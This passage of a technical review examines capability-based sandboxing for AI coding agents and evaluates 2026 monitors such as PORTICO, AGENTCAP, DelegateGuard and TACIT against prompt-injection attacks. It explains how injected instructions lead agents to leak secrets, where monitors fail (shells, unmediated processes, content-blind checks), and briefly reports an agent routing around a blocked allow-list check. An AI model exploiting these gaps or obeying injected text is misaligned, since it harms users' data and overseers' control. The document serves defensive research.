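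If the formatter requests a file through a directory's caretaker and receives an ordinary reference, that reference will keep working after the harness disables the caretaker. Miller describes a stronger pattern, the membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it in a new caretaker and revokes them all together. Neither pattern can take back information that a program has already read, such as a password.

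These intermediaries are programs and can contain mistakes. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) presented the first program logic for proving that such patterns work, more than forty years after Redell's pattern. But a mistake in a caretaker is less serious than one in the kernel, because the caretaker has access to little and only its creator relies on it.

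### Capsicum: Unix without global names

File descriptors already have some properties of capabilities. A process can't forge a descriptor, but it can pass one to another process. However, a process can also open files by path, so withholding a descriptor achieves little. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes an extension to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, that blocks access by path.

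A process enters capability mode with a single system call. It can't leave, and any process it starts is in the same mode. The kernel then denies it access to global namespaces, which are sets of names that all processes share. The researchers list eleven, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The process can still use the descriptors it holds and open files beneath a directory for which it has a descriptor. When it opens a file this way, the kernel refuses absolute paths, lookups from the working directory and any path that contains a parent reference (`..`). The ban on `..` is stricter than necessary, but the designers considered looser rules riskier.

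An ordinary descriptor also allows more than its holder usually needs. For example, a process with a read-only descriptor may still be able to change the file's permissions. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 rights the holder has. The kernel enforces attenuation, so a capability derived from another can have only the same rights or fewer.

Environment variables aren't on the list of eleven namespaces. A process in capability mode might inherit a variable containing the path to a pager, but it couldn't use that path to start the pager. The variable's value would still be wrong, and the program might fail because of it.

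Watson and colleagues adapted several existing programs. The easiest were those that open everything they need at the start. Tcpdump, which displays network traffic, works this way, and two added lines put it into capability mode before it begins reading packets. It could then no longer look up host names, because the lookup library doesn't try to read its configuration file until the first lookup, and by then the kernel blocked access to the file. The researchers solved this by having tcpdump send its lookups to a separate service.

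Sandboxing the compression program gzip added 409 lines, an increase of about 16%. The new version was at first faster than the original, which surprised the researchers. They found that the compression level, stored in a global variable, wasn't reaching the sandboxed part of the program, which therefore used the wrong method. The compiler had reported no error. State can be lost even between two parts of one program, and the resulting fault may look like a speed improvement.

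The web browser Chromium needed only about 100 lines of code to use Capsicum, compared with more than 22,000 for its sandbox on Windows. This comparison slightly overstates Capsicum's advantage, because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into processes that pass descriptors to one another. The performance overhead was low, with system calls a few percent slower and gzip taking a fixed 2.4 milliseconds longer.

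The researchers also found that starting a program from a descriptor in FreeBSD, which seemed not to use a path, does use one. The program's file contains the path of its loader, which the kernel then opens. Capsicum avoids this by starting a modified loader directly and giving it the program and the library directories as capabilities. A useful program handle therefore has to cover the loader and libraries as well as the program's own file.

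### SHILL: scripts with contracts

Coding agents mostly use short scripts that start other programs. *SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) is a scripting language designed for such scripts. A SHILL script receives files, directories and network access as arguments, along with a contract that specifies what it may do with each. It can't open a file by name.

One example SHILL script searches a directory for photographs. Its contract lets it list directories, look up their entries, get file paths and append text to an output file. If the script tried to read the output file or delete a photograph, SHILL would stop it and report which part broke the contract. A user can therefore judge the script by reading a few lines of contract instead of all its code.

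Something still has to turn names into capabilities. SHILL does this in a second kind of script, which runs with the user's full authority but can do little except open resources and pass them to the restricted scripts. This keeps the dangerous step short and easy to find.

When a script starts an ordinary program, SHILL runs it in a sandbox that allows only the capabilities the script supplies. Even `cat` needs eight more capabilities than Miller's comparison suggests, for libraries and configuration files, so SHILL lets users collect capabilities in a "wallet". A library function takes lists of directories, much like a search path, and looks them up starting from a directory capability that the user provides. There is still a search path, but the user supplies it explicitly and it can't lead outside that directory.

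Moore and colleagues tried SHILL on four tasks:

| Task | What the contracts guarantee | Running time compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Grade students' programs | no student's program can reach another student's work | 1.13 times |
| Install the Emacs editor | only the download step can use the network | no significant difference |
| Run the Apache web server | it can only read its web pages and only write to its logs | at most 1.21 times |
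| Search source code | `grep` receives exactly the files that the search selected | 6.01 times |

The search was slow because SHILL created a new sandbox for each of more than 15,000 files. This added roughly 3 milliseconds per file, a delay that would be negligible for an agent running a few dozen commands. Uninstalling Emacs took 6.61 times as long as without protection, but still less than a second, and most of that time was SHILL's startup.

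The grading task shows how much work the finer limits take. The researchers first ran an existing 61-line Bash script in a single sandbox, which took 44 lines of SHILL. This protected the rest of the computer, but one student's program could still read another's submission. To prevent this, they rewrote the script as 94 lines of SHILL. They also had to find by trial and error that the compiler needed an extra library directory and that another tool needed a place for temporary files.

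Four tasks chosen by SHILL's designers are weak evidence that developers in general would accept this work. Ana also couldn't use SHILL directly on a Mac or Linux computer, because it runs on FreeBSD, according to SHILL's *Scripting with Least Privilege*.

### WASI: directories opened in advance

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, and WASI is a set of interfaces that let these programs use files, networks and clocks. According to WASI's *Security*, a program starts with no access to the outside world. The host, the software that runs the program, decides what to provide, which in WASI's first version is mainly a set of directories the host has already opened. The project's early principles also include the aim that no program should be able to obtain a handle just by supplying a string.

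Since the second version of WASI, a program lists the kinds of access it needs, such as files, networking or environment variables, and anyone can inspect the list before running it. In the third version, whose stable interface dates to June 2026 according to WASI, the host grants network access to the program as a whole. This is more convenient because the program no longer has to pass a network handle with every operation. WASI still denies access by default, but once a program has network access, any part of its code can use the network without receiving a handle, so some ambient authority has returned. Most development tools still target the second version, according to WASI.

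Older programs can run under WASI without changes to their code, but they must first be compiled for WebAssembly. Voigt explains that WASI's library keeps a table of the directories the host has opened and their paths. When a program opens a file by path, the library finds the matching directory and supplies its capability.

### A tool that formats one file

Suppose Ana asks her agent to tidy `styles.css` in `website`. Instead of proposing a shell command, the model would call a tool like this:

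```
format(file:        one file, to read and write
       program:     one formatter, to run
       environment: language and text encoding only)
```

The harness would carry out the request in several steps:

1. When the session starts, the harness opens `website` and the formatter that Ana has chosen, including its loader and libraries, and keeps the references in a table.
2. The model asks for `styles.css` in `website`. The harness opens the file from the directory's descriptor, refuses any link, adds the file to the table and tells the model that it is number 7.
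3. The model calls `format` with the number 7, and the harness finds the file in the table. A number without an entry produces an error.
4. The harness derives a capability that allows reading and writing the file's contents but not deleting the file or changing its permissions.
5. It starts the formatter in a sandbox like Capsicum's, with this capability and the fixed environment.
6. When the formatter finishes or runs out of time, the harness revokes the capability.

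The model can only produce text, so it never holds a capability itself. It refers to a capability by a number, such as 7, which anyone could write. The security comes from the table that maps numbers to capabilities, which the model can't edit. Unix file descriptors work the same way, since a process refers to them by number and the kernel keeps the table.

The five kinds of execution state don't all go away:

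| State | In this tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory | disappears | the harness has already opened the file |
| Environment variables | shrink | the formatter receives only the two in the fixed list |
| Aliases | disappear | no shell reads the request |
| Search path | shrinks | the harness has chosen the formatter, but the formatter may look for helpers by name |
| Links | shrink | repointing a link can't redirect an open file, but hard links remain |

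Only the formatter stops depending on the working directory. If the model requests `styles.css` in `calculator` by mistake, it will receive a valid handle to the wrong file. The harness can at least show Ana which directory the handle came from.

The remaining variables can still affect the result. For example, a different text encoding might garble an accented letter. But a variable is only a string, so one that contains the path of `secrets.env` doesn't let the formatter open that file. The formatter also can't start a helper program by name unless the harness has supplied it. That failure is safe, though Ana may have to work out why some of the formatter's features have stopped working.

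Configuration files are the most awkward part of the state. Without the project's style settings, the formatter will use its defaults and may reformat the whole stylesheet. Ana would have to add a fourth argument, a read-only handle to the settings file. Anyone who edits that file can then influence the formatter, and can run code if the settings are a program, as ESLint's can be. That code could ruin `styles.css`, but it couldn't read `secrets.env` or change the site's other pages, because the formatter has no reference to them.

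### Programs that expect more

The usual objection is that existing programs are written as if they can open whatever they need, and the experience with `cat`, tcpdump and the compiler supports this. SHILL has a debugging mode that grants missing permissions as a program runs and records them, which helps someone write a suitable list afterwards. Moore and colleagues found this a useful starting point, but the list includes only what the program needed during those runs. The mode is also unsafe for programs the user distrusts, because it grants whatever they request.

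A harness developer can manage this work if the tools are few and stable. A formatter, a search program and a few git commands would cover much of what an agent runs, and one careful description of each could serve many users. Compilers and test runners are harder to describe because their requirements vary between projects and change whenever someone adds a dependency.

Some programs also need a whole directory. A tool that rebuilds Ana's site must read many files named in her pages. If a stranger edits a page to include `secrets.env`, the tool may publish that file without ever reading outside `website`. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a sandboxed program can still become a confused deputy in this way if others tell it which files to use by path. WASI's table of directories has the same weakness. Capabilities limit the damage to what the program received, so the potential damage grows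 with the size of the directory.

### Handles that cover too much

Directory handles in real systems often grant broad access. Wasmtime is a widely used program for running WebAssembly. In its *filesystem.rs*, the host marks each opened directory as read-only or read-write, and that choice applies to every file reachable beneath it. Someone who gives a formatter write access to `website` therefore also gives it access to `secrets.env`.

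Ana can solve this by granting less access, either by passing single files or by moving her secrets out of the project. SHILL's contracts are more flexible because they can limit what a program may do with the files it finds in a directory. In the grading task, programs shared one directory for temporary files but could read, change or delete only files they had created themselves, which a path rule can't easily express.

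Finer-grained handles require more decisions, though. If Ana has to choose eight capabilities each time she runs a simple program, she'll soon grant one broad capability instead. Wallets and ready-made tool descriptions help because the person who understands the program makes most of the choices once, and Ana only chooses the file.

### The wrong handle

Capabilities don't stop a model from choosing badly. If both `styles.css` and `prices.json` are in the harness's table, injected text might lead the model to format, overwrite or publish the wrong one. The harness would allow it because the reference would be genuine. Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities can't generally prevent this kind of implicit influence.

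The harness can reduce the risk by keeping the table short. For a task about one stylesheet, it could give the model only that stylesheet at the start and require a separate request for anything else. Ana could also choose the file in a dialog box, which would both identify the file and grant access to it. That works well for one file, but for a change that affects forty, she would have to either click forty times or grant access to the directory, and the clicking could become as thoughtless as approving prompts.

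### A shell among the tools

Designing the `format` tool carefully achieves little if the agent also has an ordinary shell that runs with Ana's rights. In Miller's terms, the model's authority then includes everything the shell can reach. The model could use that authority without being malicious, because when a narrow tool fails for lack of a capability, an obvious next step is to try the same job in the shell. The agent in Zhu and colleagues' test similarly found another way to run a script after an allow-list check had blocked it.

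One answer is to keep the shell but take authority away from the programs it starts. Watson and colleagues discuss a proposal for a shell that opens files itself and runs each program in a pipeline in its own sandbox. This suits programs that work like `cat` in Miller's example, many of which might need no changes. The design fits gzip less well, because gzip often finds and names files itself, and moving that work into the shell could be just as awkward.

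Another option is to sandbox the whole shell and treat it as one tool with a short list of capabilities. SHILL's first grading script did this with Bash, and the result was coarser but took little effort. Ana could let `npm test` read the project in `calculator` but write nothing. In `website`, she could also let it write to `build`, but not to the source files. It would have no network access in either project. The test entry in `package.json` could still contain any command, and a stranger's script could fill `build` with junk or report that failing tests had passed. But Ana would know which files the script could change without reading it.

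## What have capability systems for agents been shown to do?

The `format` tool is only a sketch, but in 2026 researchers built and tested several systems that give agents what they call capabilities. Across these systems the word has three meanings, and only one matches Miller's.

### Three meanings of "capability"

Suppose Ana's agent has a tool that publishes `website`. Some agent software treats the agent as having the "capability" to publish as soon as the model can see the tool's description and call it. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, argues that a description helps a model choose an action but gives it no right to take it. Mellafe Zuvic makes the same distinction. In Zhang's system, an agent can gain new tools, or write its own, without gaining access to any existing file.

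A capability token is a record of what an agent is permitted to do, for example publish `website` once before 14:05. A signature lets the system detect any change to the record. But the record may identify the site only by name, and the publishing tool then has to look up which site that name refers to.

An object capability for the same job would be a connection to Ana's web server that can replace that site's files and do nothing else. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "capability" in this sense. If somebody changes which server the name `website` refers to, the token permits publishing to the new server, but the connection still leads to the old one.

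PORTICO, AGENTCAP and DelegateGuard each put a monitor, a program that approves or refuses actions, between the model and its tools. AGENTCAP issues signed tokens, while the other two issue identifiers that the monitor looks up in its own table, much as Ana's harness looked up number 7. The effect of execution state depends on what the token or table entry refers to.

### PORTICO: handles that expire with the subtask

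An agent often needs a file for one part of a task and keeps access to it for the rest. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system for withdrawing such access. A contract written before the task begins lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant, and what is always forbidden.

In the main example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` over to `src/serialization.py`:

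| Stage | What the model does | What PORTICO does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | receives the task | offers the API file, its test file and a test command |
| Forbidden request | asks to read some packaging notes | refuses |
| Request and grant | asks for the serialization file | finds a matching rule and creates handles for the model's next step |
| Use | reads and edits the file through the handles | checks that each handle is valid for that action |
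| Closure | runs the tests, which pass | withdraws the handles |
| Later reuse | tries an old handle | refuses before anything happens |

Each handle works only for one task, one file, one kind of effect and one grant. The model may still have the file's path after the grant closes, but the path alone no longer gives it access through PORTICO's tools. The model can't keep a grant open or reopen it by writing that it still needs the file. Only trusted events count, such as the result of tests that PORTICO itself started or a decision by an authenticated person.

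To test closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. PORTICO then rejected all ten attempts to reuse a handle, while the other version allowed them. In six further cases with a live model, PORTICO stopped every late action, and the version without revocation stopped none. These actions were file writes, changes to git's records and network requests.

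This is good evidence that revocation works as designed. It is little help in estimating how often agents misuse leftover access, because the test prompted them to reuse it and the comparison version had no way to refuse.

In the broader tests, Santos-Grueiro ran 37 coding tasks five times each. Agents completed 87% of the runs with PORTICO, compared with 97% with a fixed allow-list. When PORTICO could not grant anything beyond the initial files, they completed only 21%, so the grants account for most of its usefulness. PORTICO recorded no violations in these runs, but the contract it enforced also defined what counted as a violation.

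Every arrangement, including one with full access, completed 14 tasks in real Python projects without a violation. Those runs show that PORTICO can work with real projects, but they don't show that it makes them safer. In a supplementary set of 42 combinations of task and setup, PORTICO succeeded in 31, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too early or gave the agent no way to renew it.

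PORTICO also hides actions that the agent can't currently take, on the theory that a model will base its plans on whatever it can see. Hiding actions had mixed results. In one set of tasks, PORTICO refused 67 forbidden proposals with hiding and 84 without it. In another set, it refused 48 with hiding and 39 without. No forbidden action went through in either case, so the checks at the point of use probably matter more than what the model can see.

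### AGENTCAP: a signed token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires separate authorisation for every tool call. The model proposes a call and declares a purpose from a fixed list. If the call satisfies the policy, AGENTCAP issues a short-lived signed token, and a gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool.

The token binds the permission to an agent, a session, an action, a resource and the declared purpose. It also sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In an example banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call, and the agent must already hold a token for checking the balance. The resource is a string, `bank_account/transfers`.

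The model may declare a false purpose, so AGENTCAP also checks where sensitive arguments came from. The policy treats Ana's request as trusted, so she can name the person to be paid, but AGENTCAP refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in a transaction record that somebody else wrote. However, the token doesn't record the recipient, so the guarantee depends on trusted software sending the tool the same arguments that the policy engine checked.

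An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. Let the parent token have action a, resource r, call budget b, expiry time e and remaining delegation depth d. The child token must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

For example, an agent allowed five calls until 14:05, with a delegation depth of 2, could give a helper three calls until 14:03 and a depth of 1, which would let the helper delegate once more. The gateway checks the whole chain at every use, so revoking the agent's capability also disables the helper's.

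This is a limited form of attenuation, because the action and resource stay the same. An agent with a token for editing all of `website` couldn't narrow it to a single stylesheet, but in an object-capability system the agent could do that with an intermediary.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two benchmarks that place malicious instructions in what an agent reads. AgentDojo has 949 attacks across simulated banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks that try to cause direct harm or steal data.

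| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AGENTCAP | Tasks completed under attack, without → with | Loss of completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

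AGENTCAP alone doesn't explain the zeros for GPT-5.4. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because they needed only a misleading written answer, which involves no tool call. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields that it didn't mark as untrusted. The same gaps existed with GPT-5.4, so its zeros are probably also due to the model being harder to manipulate.

The researchers also wrote the policies from the benchmarks' own descriptions of tools and tasks, an advantage over a company that would have to write its policy before it knew every task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each setting only once and left tests against attackers who adapt to the policy for future work.

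In separate tests of delegation, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to extend delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a chain of three delegations took a median of about 0.15 milliseconds.

### DelegateGuard: authority tied to a purpose

*DelegateGuard* focuses mainly on delegation. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a helper. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send certain clauses to an outside address. The helper has permission only to format this summary and put it in the reply to the user, so the monitor blocks sending anything to the outside address.

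DelegateGuard writes a permission, or grant, as

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

where h is the holder and p the purpose. L is the set of data labels the holder may handle, such as "confidential contract", O the set of permitted operations, and S the set of permitted destinations. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether somebody has revoked the grant. The monitor allows an action only if the holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination all fit the grant and every grant above it is still active.

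A child grant may cover a narrower purpose and fewer labels, operations and destinations than its parent, but never more. Revoking a grant also disables every grant derived from it. This matters when a helper resumes a job that the user has already cancelled.

The researchers prove that every data transfer the monitor allows traces back to a grant from the user through a chain of active grants, none broader than the one it came from. The proof assumes that the first grant is correct and that every transfer goes through the monitor.

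They also prove a limit on monitors that never examine the content or amount of the data. If such a monitor allows a harmless message to a permitted destination that outsiders can see, it must also allow a secret one with the same holder, purpose, operation and labels, because it can't tell the two apart. Permission to publish `website` therefore also permits publishing a page with Ana's password on it, and preventing that requires checking the content.

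The evaluation of DelegateGuard used five office workflows. Two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 attacked cases, and DelegateGuard blocked all of them. In longer conversations, where the model could try again after a refusal, secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. All nine leaks were in code review, where the permitted destination was a public comment. With DelegateGuard in place, all 45 runs that contained no attack were completed.

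A simple allow-list of destinations did as well as DelegateGuard on some tests. Of 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the granted permissions, the same three got past both. But the allow-list permitted ten other actions that DelegateGuard blocked. Five used a permission after the user had cancelled the task, and five sent the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination. A program that scanned outgoing messages for secrets stopped every leak in the 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

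DelegateGuard depends heavily on the initial grant. When the researchers added one outside destination to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The design has trusted software label the data, but in the 26-attack test the monitor relied on labels declared by the untrusted agent, which could leave one out.

### Agents that hold object references

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent's programs do hold object references. The model writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools one by one. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that uses a capability it doesn't have.

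A program might receive a file-system object that lets it open files in one directory. The object is valid only inside a marked block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep it after the block ends. This resembles PORTICO's closure, but the compiler catches the forbidden reuse before the program runs.

TACIT also returns the contents of secret files in a wrapper. The program can process the wrapped contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, so those functions can't print the secret or send it anywhere. The user can read the result, but the agent's model receives only asterisks.

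Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 of them, the agent encountered injected text meant to obtain secrets during ordinary work, and in the other 11 the user tried to obtain them. No secret appeared in the agent's output when TACIT used the wrapper. Without it, secrets appeared in 2 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5. They also adapted AgentDojo to TACIT, and one attack succeeded across 1,926 trials. The policy allowed the agent to quote hotel reviews, and the ones it quoted contained the attacker's recommendation.

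Agents completed about as many tasks by writing typed programs as they did with ordinary tools. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems. On simulated customer service tasks, three models all did slightly better with TACIT.

The guarantee ends when the program starts an external command. TACIT compares the command's name with an allow-list, and its interface takes the name, the arguments and the working directory as strings. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that protection is then only as good as the allow-list. They recommend adding a sandbox and suggest allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But git can start helper programs named in its settings, and `sbt`, a build tool for Scala, runs code from the project's build files.

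The agent in the SWE-bench evaluation had shell operations as well as file objects, so its success doesn't show that a coding agent can work using only object references.

LACUNA, from the same research group, goes further by letting the model's code call the model again. The variables available at the point of that call act as the agent's permissions. Zhao and colleagues identify starting external processes as ambient authority and recommend a compiler setting that forbids it. Somebody would then have to give a coding agent a separate function for each compiler or test runner.

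LACUNA had a larger drop in performance in one comparison. On 392 customer-service tasks with a DeepSeek model, it solved 76.0%, while an agent with ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par", but the 14-point gap is considerable.

### What each permission fixes

A permission can withstand a change in execution state only if it fixes the relevant part of that state, or if the tool doesn't depend on it. The systems differ in what they fix:

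| System | Working directory | Environment | Program | File or destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORTICO | not fixed | not fixed | a class of command | a normalised path |
| AGENTCAP | not fixed | not fixed | the name of a tool | a text label for a resource |
| DelegateGuard | not fixed | not fixed | the name of an operation | the name of a destination |
| TACIT, external commands | a string | not fixed | a command name | whatever the command opens |
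| TACIT, its own file operations | not needed | not needed | its own library | a path under a chosen directory |
| Agent libOS, git operations | kept by the system | dangerous git settings disabled or refused | git, found without trusting the project | a verified repository |

Of the three monitors, PORTICO comes closest to fixing which file a call will use. It converts paths to a standard form before comparing them, and its tests included different spellings of the same path. But the handle's table entry identifies the file by its path, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't describe keeping the file open, so a link might still change after the check and before the tool opens the file. PORTICO must also ensure that a grant doesn't end between the check and the action. Santos-Grueiro says that any version handling several calls at once must recheck the handle immediately before the action.

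AGENTCAP and DelegateGuard authorise a name and leave the tool to resolve it. Neither records anything like the file numbers and content digest in Jing's credentials. Authorising a name is enough for some tools, such as those that take the account numbers ScopeGate compares.

None of the evaluations of the three monitors tested a changed working directory, environment variable or search path. The monitors' perfect scores are therefore evidence about stale permissions, injected requests and excessive delegation, but not about the bypasses that defeat rules for shell commands.

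### Why a shell strains the monitors

All three monitors assume complete mediation, meaning that every action with an effect goes through the monitor, and a correct catalogue of what each tool call can do. Both assumptions are reasonable for a tool that sends one payment. With a shell command, however, the monitor handles only the original call, not the later actions of programs the command starts.

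In PORTICO's own example, the agent can still run the test command after its grant for the serialization file has ended. The command runs code from a test file that the agent may edit, and that code can open files without a handle, using the rights of the account it runs under. PORTICO would block its own tools from opening the serialization file, but only a sandbox could stop the test process from opening it. Santos-Grueiro treats sandboxing as a separate layer and limits PORTICO's guarantee to the mediated tools.

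For shell commands, PORTICO tries to identify the files, network addresses, packages and git records involved. If it can't classify a command, it refuses it or requires explicit approval. Like other command checks, this part of PORTICO is limited because a command's text may not determine its effect. PORTICO's audit covered the commands used in the experiments, not shell syntax in general.

AGENTCAP's check on the source of an argument doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose a policy protects the command given to a shell tool, and Ana asks her agent to run `npm test`. The command comes from a trusted source, so AGENTCAP should accept it in both `calculator` and `website`, even though it has different effects in each.

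DelegateGuard has to monitor every tool call, message, memory write and delegation. Its designers also require a network policy that stops helpers from opening their own connections. That policy is essential when a shell is available, because a program started from the shell could otherwise contact an outside server without going through DelegateGuard.

An alternative is to replace a risky command with a more limited tool, as Zhang does for git in Agent libOS. The model chooses from fixed operations on one repository and can't supply arbitrary git arguments. The system disables hooks, pagers and editors. If the repository's settings specify certain other helper programs, the system rejects the operation before running it.

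Before changing anything, the agent must also present a value it got when it last read the repository. The value depends on the current branches, the settings and the state of the working files. Agent libOS locks the repository and checks the value again just before the change, so an operation planned for one state doesn't start in another. In Li's notation, the request includes a summary of part of σ as well as the command.

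Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 tasks that covered files, shell commands, git and other tools, and reports 0 out of 119 for both unauthorised effects and wrongful refusals. The tests came with the system and measure specified cases, not everyday development. Agent libOS also isn't a sandbox, so if the agent has separate permission to run an interpreter, a script can start ordinary git with the user's rights and bypass all these precautions.

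*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes INTENTCAP, a design in which a language model proposes a short-lived permission for each task, based on the user's request and other sources. A fixed program checks the permission before anything takes effect. Each source can fill in only certain parts of the permission, so a document can't set a destination that only the user may choose. INTENTCAP enforces the permission in both the agent's tools and the operating system, which can keep checking a program after a shell has started it.
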